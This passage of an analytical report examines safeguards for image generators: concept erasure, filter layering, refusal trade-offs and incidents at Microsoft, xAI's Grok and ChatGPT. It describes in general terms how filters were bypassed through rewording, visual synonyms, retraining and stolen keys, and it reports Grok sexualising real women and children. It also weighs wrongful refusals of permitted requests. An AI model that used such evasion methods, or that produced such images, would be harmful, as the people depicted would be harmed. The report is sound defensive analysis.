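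In a test with one picture for each I2P prompt, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 134 after erasure. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of its training data, produced 417 such pictures. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so the filtering may not account for the whole difference between 796 and 417.

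Stronger erasure with ESD removed more nudity but also did more damage to images of ordinary objects. At a strength of η = 1, ESD removed 83% of the nudity and reduced the share of ordinary objects that a classifier could recognise by 7%. At η = 10, the figures were 92% and 34%.

In another test, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's recognition rate for the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the rate for the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly but badly distorted other objects. Erasing churches mainly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the pictures as churches.

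*CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting the named concept without considering related ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another method that aligns the erased concept with a broader category, so a named artist's style might be matched to "painting".

### Changing the text encoder

Developers can also change the text encoder. The image network works only from the embedding, so if the encoder maps a prohibited phrase to the embedding of a harmless one, the network draws something harmless.

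Huang and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. Safe-CLIP trains the encoder with a loss that separates harmful text from the pictures it would normally match. Diff-QuickFix calculates new values for a single part of the encoder in one step, so that a harmful concept leads to a harmless target such as "painting". AdvUnlearn uses one procedure to search for prompts that bring the prohibited content back and another to adjust the encoder until those prompts fail.

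The network can still draw the content after the encoder is changed, so the change acts much like a prompt filter inside the model and is also vulnerable to rewording. A visual synonym already has a harmless-looking embedding, so the encoder has nothing obvious to redirect. Training the encoder on a wider range of prompts can help, but it risks changing how the encoder interprets harmless requests.

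### Which measures withstand rewording?

Huang and colleagues compared these approaches in July 2026 while testing their own defence, AEGIS. They chose 16 existing defences but left one out of the results because it ruined the pictures. The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now more than four years old.

The nudity tests used explicit prompts from I2P, 89 visual synonyms, and two collections of machine-optimised prompts, which came from programs that search for text that defeats safety measures. The next table groups the defences by what they change and gives the median share of pictures that NudeNet flagged, with the range in brackets. It shows Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting and, for machine-optimised prompts, the collection that was harder for the undefended model.

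| What the defence changes | Explicit prompts | Machine-optimised prompts | Visual synonyms | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | 45% | 94% | 98% | 68.6 |
| Text encoder (3 defences) | 26% (3–41%) | 65% (1–92%) | 49% (17–82%) | 70.1 (67.3–77.4) |
| Image network (7 defences) | 16% (3–47%) | 23% (4–96%) | 24% (11–83%) | 70.1 (67.6–113.3) |
| Embeddings or sampling, with the weights unchanged (5 defences) | 13% (7–33%) | 77% (22–89%) | 55% (37–73%) | 72.6 (68.1–80.4) |
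| AEGIS | 2% | 9% | 3% | 69.0 |

(The FID values are much higher than those for Safe Latent Diffusion above because Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts instead of 30,000, and small samples inflate the measure.)

Judging by the medians, defences that change the image network did about as well as steering on explicit prompts, and much better once the wording changed. But the ranges are so wide that the specific method matters more than its type. ESD-u, which is meant to work regardless of wording, let through 80% of the visual synonyms, while a defence that prunes the neurons most responsible for nudity let through 11%. AdvUnlearn did better against rewording than most of the network changes, although it alters only the encoder.

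ESD-u also did far worse on explicit prompts than in the original tests. It reduced the flagged share only from 45% to 39%, whereas Gandikota and colleagues reported an 83% fall. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues kept only I2P prompts that produce inappropriate pictures at least half the time.

The results for violence instead favour the defences that leave the weights unchanged. Without a defence, 65% of the pictures from 121 visual synonyms counted as violent. The four defences that change the image network reduced this to between 12% and 30%, and the four that leave the weights unchanged to between 5% and 21%. Safe Latent Diffusion and Safe-CLIP each let through only 5% for violence, but 55% and 49% respectively for nudity. The location of a safety measure therefore does not predict well how it handles rewording.

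The choice of training examples may matter more. Huang and colleagues retrained three of the older defences with visual synonyms among the examples. For nudity, the share that ESD let through fell from 80% to 0%, AdvUnlearn's from 17% to 0%, and the pruning method's from 11% to 7%. Retraining had mixed effects on image quality, although Huang and colleagues emphasise the loss. ESD's FID worsened slightly, from 69.4 to 70.5, and the pruning method's worsened from 72.3 to 82.9, but AdvUnlearn's improved from 77.4 to 70.2. The retrained defences also distorted some harmless pictures that resemble prohibited ones, such as pictures of chopped tomatoes.

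AEGIS had the same advantage. It leaves the weights unchanged and monitors the small set of attention heads that help carry unsafe content into the picture. When their output becomes similar to a reference prompt, AEGIS pushes it away from that prompt. Huang and colleagues had located those heads using visual synonyms from the same automatic process that wrote the test prompts, so the results of 0% and 3% show how well the defences handle a familiar kind of rewording. AEGIS also did well on explicit and machine-optimised prompts, which it had not learned from, and added less than a second to the 3.1 seconds that a picture took.

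NudeNet's settings make all the nudity figures harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if the detector found an exposed belly, armpit or foot, so an ordinary beach scene could count. The figures are still useful for comparing defences, but 98% is not the share of pictures a service would prohibit.

Protection was much weaker on FLUX.1, a newer generator. With visual synonyms, AEGIS reduced the flagged share from 85% to 40% for nudity and from 58% to 26% for violence. EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for newer models, lowered these shares only to 81% and 55%.

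The comparison also omits blocklists, separate prompt classifiers and output filters, so it does not show whether built-in measures work better than added ones. Blocklists lose most of their recall when users choose synonyms, and the better network changes clearly do not fail that badly. Output filters are a stronger alternative than blocklists because they check the image itself, whatever the prompt was. An operator of a hosted service can combine them with built-in measures.

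### What open weights change

The case for built-in safety is strongest when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone running the model can then leave out a separate filter, or Safe Latent Diffusion and AEGIS, which are extra steps in the sampling code. A changed text encoder is part of the weights, but it is a separate component, so a user who has the original encoder can put it back. Erasure and data filtering leave nothing to switch off, so a user who wants the missing content has to train the model to produce it, which takes images, computation and some skill.

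Further training can accidentally bring back a concept that was erased from a model, and people routinely train open models further, for example to draw their own pet. This later finding contradicts Gandikota and colleagues, who concluded that nobody could circumvent erasure even with access to the weights, and that an erased model was therefore safe to distribute.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, measured this with models from which various methods had erased nudity. They trained each model further on four photographs of a dog, then tested it again with ordinary prompts and prompts optimised to defeat the erasure. The table gives the success rates before and after one common kind of customisation.

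| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing, which learns from pictures of the concept as well as its name, performed very well at first but poorly after further training on the dog photographs. A test at release may therefore be a poor guide to how long the erasure will last. ResAlign and SHACE held up better because their developers designed them with further training in mind. How well the erasure lasted also depended on the concept. Van Gogh's style hardly returned under most of the methods, while the success rate for generating guns rose from 2% to 24% with ESD.

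Li and colleagues based their own method, SHACE, on the finding that some attention heads barely change during ordinary further training, and that in erased models the output of these heads drifts back towards that of the original model. SHACE therefore keeps the erasure out of the 30 most stable heads and puts it elsewhere in the network. After further training on the dog photographs, the success rate for guns rose from 0% to only 6% with this precaution, compared with 34% without it. Protecting 30 randomly chosen heads worked just as well on ordinary prompts, with a rate of 4%, but the rate for optimised prompts was 42%, compared with 16% for SHACE, so the results only partly confirm the explanation based on stable heads.

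These are accidents, in which the new training pictures had nothing to do with the erased concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind, including SHACE, has a general guarantee against someone deliberately teaching the model the concept again. The survey of concept erasure describes one attempt to make this harder by preparing the weights in advance so that unauthorised further training works badly.

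Deliberate retraining also defeats data filtering. Creţu and colleagues trained their filtered models further on pictures of children. The models then needed about as few prompts as unfiltered ones to produce a child with glasses, and the children they produced looked only about two years older. Retraining could restore the concept even when the original filter had been perfect. It took a tiny fraction of the effort of training a generator from scratch, and once one person has done it, others can copy the retrained model.

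Creţu and colleagues propose that restoring a missing concept to an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new model. By that demanding standard, they conclude, removing children from the training data gives an open-weight model no protection. They call the protection for closed models "limited". Users of a hosted model generally cannot retrain it, unless the provider sells retraining as a service, as OpenAI has done for GPT-4o. Otherwise they have to rely on prompts, so the relevant standard is how many prompts they need, and 12 were enough in the tests with glasses.

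## How much do several layers add, and what do they cost lawful users?

A service that runs both a prompt filter and an output filter usually blocks a request if either one flags it. The second filter helps only when it catches something the first one misses, so its value depends on whether the two miss the same requests. Their false positives also add up, because a permitted request now has to pass both.

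OpenAI has published figures on both effects, but for different systems. Its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 measured how much two filters catch together, and its earlier tests of GPT-4o measured how many permitted requests an additional layer blocked.

### How often two filters miss the same picture

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in April 2026 with 3,112 adversarial prompts, which it wrote to produce prohibited pictures. In standard mode, the model drew such a picture for 685 of them, or 22.0%, according to an automated grader. OpenAI scored each filter on all 685 pictures, whether or not the other filter had caught them. It published the totals in the table below and the two figures for pictures that the output filter missed. The other two figures are calculated by subtraction.

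| | Output filter catches it | Output filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter catches it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt filter misses it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The prompt filter caught 77.2% of the prohibited pictures and the output filter 87.3%. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%.

If the two filters' errors were independent, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

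0.228 × 0.127 = 0.029

If the two filters' misses were independent, both would have missed 2.9% of the pictures, or about 20. They actually both missed 27, or 3.9%. If the prompt filter had let through every picture that the output filter missed, both would have missed 87, and the prompt filter would have added nothing. The actual result is much closer to independence than to this complete overlap.

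The filters may still share some weaknesses. The prompt filter caught 69% of the pictures that the output filter missed, compared with 78% of those that the output filter caught. But the gap between 20 and 27 pictures is small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one test out of 20.

Two filters will probably miss some of the same requests anyway, because some prohibited requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of them are blatant and each filter misses 5% of these, while the other half are subtle and each filter misses 35%. Suppose also that the filters' errors are independent within each half. Each filter then misses 20% overall. If their errors were also independent overall, 4% of prohibited requests would get past both, but the actual share is 6.25%, the average of 0.05² and 0.35².

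The overlap is probably small because the prompt filter checks text and the output filter checks the image. A visual synonym that gets past the prompt filter does not affect the output filter. The prompt may also plainly name a small detail that the output filter overlooks.

This near-independence holds for a fixed list of prompts. A person who keeps rewording a refused request is in effect searching for wordings that both filters miss, and the 3.9% figure is a poor guide to how soon they will find one. Independent testers who refined their prompts against OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had far more success, especially with hateful content.

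The count of 27 also depends on the grader, which judged the other 2,427 pictures acceptable. If it was wrong about 1% of those, and the filters missed the same ones, another 24 prohibited pictures would have got through, nearly doubling the total. This could easily happen if the grader and the filters tend to miss the same kinds of pictures.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the prompts had a safe result. That figure includes the 2,427 prompts that produced an acceptable picture even without the filters. It also counts every blocked request as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI does not report how many of those 2,427 pictures its filters would have blocked.

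### Fewer prohibited pictures, but the same number getting through

The thinking mode of Images 2.0 is trained to turn prohibited requests into permissible ones, so it is in effect another layer ahead of the other two. It cut the share of prohibited pictures from 22.0% to 6.7% on the same adversarial prompts.

However, the filters caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures that remained. The prompt filter's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, the output filter's from 87.3% to 76.9%, and their combined recall from 96.1% to 87.5%. The next table uses OpenAI's counts to show how many prohibited pictures would reach the user per 1,000 adversarial prompts.

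| Filters in use | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 67 |
| Prompt filter only | 50 | 35 |
| Output filter only | 28 | 15 |
| Both | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Without any filters, thinking mode is more than three times as safe as standard mode. With both filters, the two are practically equal.

Recall was lower in thinking mode because each filter missed a larger share of the prohibited pictures, not because the filters' errors overlapped more. If their errors had been independent, 12.0% of thinking mode's prohibited pictures would have gone uncaught, close to the actual 12.5%. OpenAI attributes the drop in prohibited pictures to the training but does not explain the lower recall. The most likely reason is that thinking mode recognises and rewrites mainly the blatant requests, which are also the ones the filters would have caught.

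The numbers fit this explanation well. Scaled down to 3,112 prompts, thinking mode produced about 208 prohibited pictures. The filters caught 182 of them and missed 26. In standard mode, they caught 658 and missed 27. Thinking mode therefore prevented about 476 pictures that the filters would have blocked anyway, but only about one that would have reached the user.

An engineer who tested the parts separately would have expected a much better result. Multiplying thinking mode's 6.7% by the 3.9% that the filters missed in standard mode gives 0.26%, less than a third of the actual 0.84%. A filter's recall depends on both the filter and the pictures that reach it, so it has to be measured again whenever an earlier part of the system changes.

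The comparison is less precise than these percentages make it look. OpenAI judged that the first run in thinking mode produced too few prohibited pictures to estimate recall well, so it ran the same prompts again and pooled the results, giving 6,944 pictures. Because 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112, some prompts must have contributed more pictures than others. With only 27 and 58 missed pictures to compare, the true rate in thinking mode could be anywhere from about 40% lower than in standard mode to about 50% higher. The repeats widen that range further, because a second picture from the same prompt adds less information than one from a new prompt.

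Thinking mode still has advantages that are not reflected in the final figures. It would be an important safeguard if a filter failed. When it rewrites a request, the user also gets a picture instead of a refusal, which is better for someone with a lawful purpose if the picture is still of some use. OpenAI's figures do not cover how often thinking mode alters a request that was already permissible.

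### Images 2.5 and 2.6

In September 2026, OpenAI published the system card for Images 2.5. OpenAI had tested the model's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst showed the user a prohibited picture for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41%, and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. The table gives Sunburst's results by category.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
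|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
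| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

Going from 1.64% to 1.09% would cut the number of prohibited pictures by a third, but the difference was not statistically significant overall or in any single category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is suited to comparing two systems on the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts where the two systems had different outcomes, and checks whether one system did better on them more often than chance would explain.

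The sexual category shows why a seemingly large improvement can fail this test. OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used, but the percentages fit a set of 193, in which Images 2.0 produced four prohibited pictures and Sunburst produced one. In the most favourable case, Sunburst fixed three failures and introduced none. If both models were equally likely to do better on each of those three prompts, the same model would do better on all three 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), which is well above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

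The table shows that the system stops different kinds of content in different ways. For sexual prompts it relies almost entirely on blocking, and only about one in ten led to a safe picture, compared with nearly nine in ten hate prompts. The weakest category is wrongdoing, where the filters blocked 78% of the requests that did not end in a safe picture, compared with more than 99% for sexual content.

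Some results for Images 2.5 follow the same pattern as thinking mode. For hate, the share of safe pictures rose from 82.7% to 87.7% and the share of blocked requests fell by the same amount, while the share of prohibited pictures that users would see stayed at 0.36%. Flare's results for violence changed in the same way, with more safe pictures, fewer blocks and an unchanged share of prohibited pictures (1.93%). The numbers are small, but they again suggest that improvements to the generator mostly prevent pictures that the filters would have blocked anyway.

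Only results within the same system card are comparable. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% of the adversarial prompts in standard mode in the first card, but 1.64% in the second. The model had the same name in both tests, so the change must come from the prompts, the grading or the configuration of the safeguards. Sunburst, OpenAI's newer model, let through 1.09% in the second card. That is better than Images 2.0 did in the same card, though it would look worse next to the figure from the first.

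OpenAI also chose the prompts for both tests, and a company tends to test the kinds of rewording it already knows about, which are also the kinds it has trained its filters to catch. The prompts were evidently still difficult, since more than a fifth of them would have produced prohibited pictures without filters. OpenAI acknowledges that its findings for Images 2.5 apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested, and that the automated labels may contain errors.

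OpenAI announced that Images 2.6, which followed in November, can also make GIFs. An animation has many frames, so an output filter has more chances to be wrong. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and a GIF has 30 frames. If the errors on different frames were independent, the filter would block about 3% of harmless animations (1 − 0.999³⁰). In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would mostly coincide and the figure would be well below 3%. Checking only a few frames would lower it further, but the filter could then miss a prohibited frame. A filter that checks frames one at a time can also miss a movement that is objectionable only as a sequence.

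### What another layer costs

OpenAI's March 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generation includes the share of permitted requests that the safeguards refuse, a figure missing from its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing a prohibited picture and how often it accepted a permitted request, first with only the prompt and output filters and then with the chat model also able to refuse.

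It did this on three sets of requests. Outside testers wrote the first set by hand while trying to defeat the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. A program wrote the second set from OpenAI's policies. For the third set, OpenAI chose text prompts to resemble real use.

| Requests | No prohibited picture: filters only | No prohibited picture: with chat refusals | Permitted requests accepted: filters only | Permitted requests accepted: with chat refusals |
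|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Written by a program | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Resembling real use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the testers' requests, the chat model stopped about a third of the prohibited pictures that the filters had let through, reducing their share from 4.5% to 2.9%. It also refused about one in eleven of the permitted requests that the filters had accepted. With equal numbers of permitted and prohibited requests, the chat model would have refused about five permitted requests for each additional prohibited picture it stopped. On the program's requests, the ratio would have been more than eleven to one.

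The third set is much more reassuring for ordinary users. There the chat model raised wrongful refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The likely reason is that testers write requests close to the limits of the rules, where it is hardest to tell a permitted request from a prohibited one, while most real requests are nowhere near them. But the chat model also did little good on this set, reducing prohibited pictures only from 7.1% to 6.8%. (It is odd that more prohibited pictures got through here than in the adversarial tests. The sets may differ in how many of their requests broke the rules.)

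An average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. Someone who asks for birthday cards will almost never be wrongly refused, but someone who illustrates war history or sex education makes requests close to what the filters block every day. For that person, the 14.4% refusal rate on the testers' requests may be a better guide than 0.7%.

How often chat refusals blocked permitted requests also varied by subject. On 364 erotic or borderline requests from the testers, chat refusals lowered the acceptance rate for permitted requests from 91.2% to 88.4%, a much smaller drop than the 8.5 points across all subjects. Most of the wrongful refusals the chat model added must therefore have come from other kinds of request. Safety also improved only slightly, from 97.1% to 97.9%, or about three requests out of 364.

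An operator can reduce false positives by blocking a request only when both filters flag it. If one filter wrongly flags 2% of permitted requests and the other 3%, and their errors are independent, this rule refuses only 0.06% of permitted requests, while blocking on either flag refuses 4.9%. But in the test of Images 2.0, requiring both flags would have lowered recall from 96.1% to 68.5%, because each filter caught many pictures that the other missed. As a compromise, an operator can send requests flagged by only one filter to a slower, more accurate check.

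### Mistakes and rules

Safeguards restrict lawful users more than the count of wrongful refusals shows. The tests count a refusal as an error only if the service's own rules permit the request, and those rules forbid many things that are legal. For instance, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation, it refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and those refusals counted as correct.

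Changing a rule can therefore help lawful users more than improving a filter. With DALL·E, OpenAI had tried to prevent all pictures of public figures. For GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, and kept its general rules on violence, hate and erotic content. OpenAI said this would allow uses such as satire and political speech. It also permitted hateful symbols in critical, educational or otherwise neutral contexts, and violence in art and fiction. Filters have to do more to apply these exceptions than to enforce a ban. To allow a hateful symbol in educational material, for example, a filter must judge the context as well as recognise the symbol.

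A rule can also turn an ordinary classification error into a refusal. At launch, users could not edit photographs of real children, so OpenAI used a classifier to detect children in uploaded photographs and set it to treat doubtful cases as children. On a test set of almost 4,000 pictures, the classifier found 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children, but only 80% of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children were labelled correctly. It therefore applied that label to about 1,350 pictures, about 270 of them wrongly.

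Most of those 270 were probably adults, since the classifier recognised only 77.6% of the 919 photorealistic adults as adults. OpenAI warned that it might flag younger-looking adults, so a young woman could be unable to edit her own photograph. OpenAI accepted this because the opposite mistake, letting someone alter a picture of a real child, seemed much worse. The acceptable number of wrongful refusals depends on the harm the filter is meant to prevent, so a single threshold for all subjects would make little sense.

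### False alarms about child abuse

Filter errors in either direction are most serious for images of child sexual abuse. Services can detect known images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of images that investigators have verified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to estimate whether it shows abuse. OpenAI's November 2026 classifier does this, and vetted organisations can use it for free.

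Here precision, the share of flags that are correct, matters as much as recall, because a person usually has to review what the classifier flags and each false alarm takes time away from real cases. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organisations need both figures to choose a threshold and to decide when a human should review an image. They write that before this release, platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers disclosed very little about performance, partly for fear of criticism or legal liability.

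*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, and the number of innocent images flagged would fall by more than 48%. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, with 200 of them abusive. The abusive share of flagged images would rise from 20% to 38%, and false alarms would fall from 800 to 320, a drop of 60%.

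Three companies that tested the classifier early also gave figures, but each measured something different. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The other three were not necessarily false alarms, since a company may have other reasons for not banning someone. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure is recall, which does not measure false alarms.

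A user wrongly flagged for seeking abusive material can lose access to their account as well as the picture. When someone tries to find such material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports. Repeated violations can get the account closed or the user reported to the authorities. Starting with a warning and a short pause limits the damage if the first flag was a mistake.

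Adding a second classifier would not necessarily fix the uneven recall of OpenAI's, which was 61.3% for images tagged as showing Black children and up to 90.3% for other groups. If the second classifier had the same recall for each group and made independent errors, the share of images missed would fall from 38.7% to 15.0% for Black children and from 9.7% to 0.9% for the best-protected group. But an abuse image of a Black child would go from being four times as likely to escape detection as one of a child in the best-protected group to being about 16 times as likely. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other companies' classifiers, so a second product may well have the same weakness and so help even less.

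### Four billion images a week

On the largest services, even a small error rate affects many people. If OpenAI's safeguards wrongly blocked one permitted picture in 1,000, then 4 billion pictures a week would mean about 4 million wrongful blocks. Two filters that each had this error rate would wrongly block between 4 and 8 million pictures a week, depending on how much their errors overlapped.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is prohibited, and the filters catch 96% of those, about the same share as in OpenAI's test of standard mode. In a week they would stop 3.84 million prohibited pictures and let 160,000 through. They would also wrongly block nearly 4 million permitted ones, so more than half of the blocks would be mistakes.

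In this example, a stricter setting that halved the number of prohibited pictures getting through would stop 80,000 more of them a week. If it also raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would refuse another 4 million permitted requests a week, or 50 for each additional prohibited picture it stopped. Many people would accept that tradeoff to block sexual images of children, but few would accept it to block company logos.

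OpenAI has not published the false positive rate for its current services. The closest published figure is GPT-4o's 0.7% on prompts resembling real use, which would mean 28 million wrongful refusals a week. That rate is probably too high for today's overall traffic, because OpenAI drew those prompts from its safety categories, where mistakes are more likely than with everyday requests such as birthday cards, and it has since replaced the generator and much of the filtering.

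## Whom do filters stop in practice, and what do laws ask of them?

Tests with prepared prompts can measure how well a filter recognises prohibited requests, but they cannot show who makes such requests on public services, what happens to the people in the pictures, or how quickly a company repairs a fault. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 offer some evidence on these points, though much of it comes from companies defending themselves or from security firms with a commercial interest in alarming results.

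### Two cases at Microsoft

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the message board 4chan and on X. One post drew more than 47 million views before X removed it. X also blocked searches for her name for two days, but users kept reposting the pictures, and copies reached other platforms.

At least some of the pictures of Taylor Swift probably came from Microsoft Designer, an image generator that already had filters. Members of a Telegram group had discussed ways to make Microsoft's tools produce pornographic pictures of celebrities, and Graphika, a company that studies disinformation, traced the Swift pictures to a 4chan community. Microsoft then changed Designer to prevent further abuse. This evidence does not prove where any particular picture came from.

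Even if Designer's filters had stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the remaining one could have produced the picture that millions of people saw. Microsoft could make the generator stricter afterwards, but it could not recall the copies. A low bypass rate is weak protection for someone as famous as Swift, because strangers will pass on pictures of her.

The second case began in December 2024, when Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that members had collected customers' access keys exposed on the public internet and used them to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Microsoft said the group then resold this access with instructions for making prohibited pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft cancelled the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and got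 the court's permission to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These are one side's allegations in a civil case. If they are true, account security failed before any filter did, and suspending the account is a poor punishment because it falls on a customer whose only mistake was leaving a key exposed.

### How much filtering did Grok have?

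In the last days of 2025, huge numbers of X users began asking Grok, the chatbot of X Corp.'s sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs, most of them women and girls. The fullest public account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which gives the findings of an investigation under PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses.

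Grok's account on X could edit pictures from about April 2025, and the first reports of people using it to undress women in photographs date from May. In July, xAI introduced a new model that better preserved the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Four days later, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16.

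Estimates of the scale vary. News reports gave figures of more than 6,000 sexualised pictures an hour, and 1.8 million between 29 December and 8 January. These are consistent, since 1.8 million over 11 days is about 6,800 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million for the same period, including more than 23,000 showing children. The Commissioner took no position on the total but concluded that such images were present on the companies' platforms, which the companies had not denied.

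By 3 March, Irish police had 244 investigations into pictures generated by Grok, about half of which concerned child sexual abuse material. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI that month over abuse images that a user had allegedly made from pictures of them.

Whether this counts as a failure of filters depends on how much filtering there was. xAI told the Commissioner that it had filtered inputs and outputs, for instance with classifiers that checked for certain keywords, and had compared pictures with lists of known abuse images. Keyword checks and such lists do little against a new picture made with a reworded prompt. Both companies blamed "adversarial users" who had deliberately got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

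That can explain only part of what happened. Many users asked Grok in plain language to edit a photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini, and it posted the result as a public reply. Reuters counted 102 attempts of this kind in ten minutes on 2 January. Even a simple prompt filter can recognise a plain request, so xAI more likely had not set any filter to block these. Its acceptable-use policy banned sexualising children and showing people "in a pornographic manner", and xAI may not have thought that an adult in a swimsuit broke either rule. If so, the fault was in the rules, and a more accurate filter would not have fixed it.

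The companies' risk assessments support this reading. xAI foresaw that someone could use Grok to make pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. One of its safeguards was to limit what people could do without logging in, so that most misuse would come from accounts it could ban. X Corp., which runs X, did not extend its assessment to the July model until March 2026.

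On 8 January, 11 days after the companies say they began investigating, xAI blocked requests to Grok's account on X for sexualised pictures of identifiable people. It also limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. X Corp. suspended users who had broken the rules repeatedly or egregiously and reported some to the police.

X Corp. later told the Commissioner that these steps had cut violations by about half. The Commissioner found this unconvincing because X Corp. had not disclosed how many violations there were before the cut, and xAI supplied no figures for the separate Grok app and website. On 26 January CBS News reported that Grok would still undress people in images without their consent.

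xAI then added more safeguards, including better detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that the safeguards worked. They declined, though they agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring. In June the Commissioner declared the complaint well-founded and still unresolved. By then the companies had several layers of protection, but they had not demonstrated that these were effective.

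### ChatGPT and the repairs that did not hold

Mindgard, a British AI security company, reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) that it could get round ChatGPT's filters to produce sexualised images of both invented and real people. Mindgard says it discovered the bypass on 1 January 2026. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February.

In June, the BBC reported a separate finding by researchers at Mindgard. They had slightly altered a widely shared prompt for funny pictures, and ChatGPT responded with scenes of graphic violence, some of them sexualised. The BBC saw how the chatbot had received its instructions and reviewed a number of the pictures, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT made them. This shows that the failure is possible, but not how often other users would encounter it.

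Mindgard says it alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI acted again after the BBC contacted it. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quotes the company's reply: "We've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." Mindgard says further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures. After OpenAI said it had fixed one way to make nude deepfakes of real people, the researchers also showed the BBC a new one.

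The June finding is unusual because the prompt did not specify what the pictures should show. A prompt filter therefore had little to detect, and the check on the finished picture should have been the main protection. OpenAI's rules may have made that check harder. They forbid extreme gore but allow it in scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, and a vague prompt gives no context to show whether one of these exceptions applies.

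The known harm was small compared with that in the Grok case. The people in the June pictures were AI-generated adults, and there is no sign that anyone used the method to target a victim. Some of the results left Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the method, "shaken, and in tears".

### Who gives up and who keeps trying

A filter that a security researcher can bypass may still stop most of the people who encounter it. Besides blocking requests, a hosted service can deter misuse by adding friction (making attempts slower, more expensive or more awkward), suspending accounts, logging who asked for what, and fixing faults quickly. The table gives a rough assessment of how well each measure works against different users, based largely on the four cases.

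| User | Friction | Account suspension | Logs | Quick repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks by accident | Little use | Punishes an innocent person | Help the company find the fault | Very useful |
| Casual tester | Very useful | Useful if the user values the account | Little use unless someone acts on them | Very useful |
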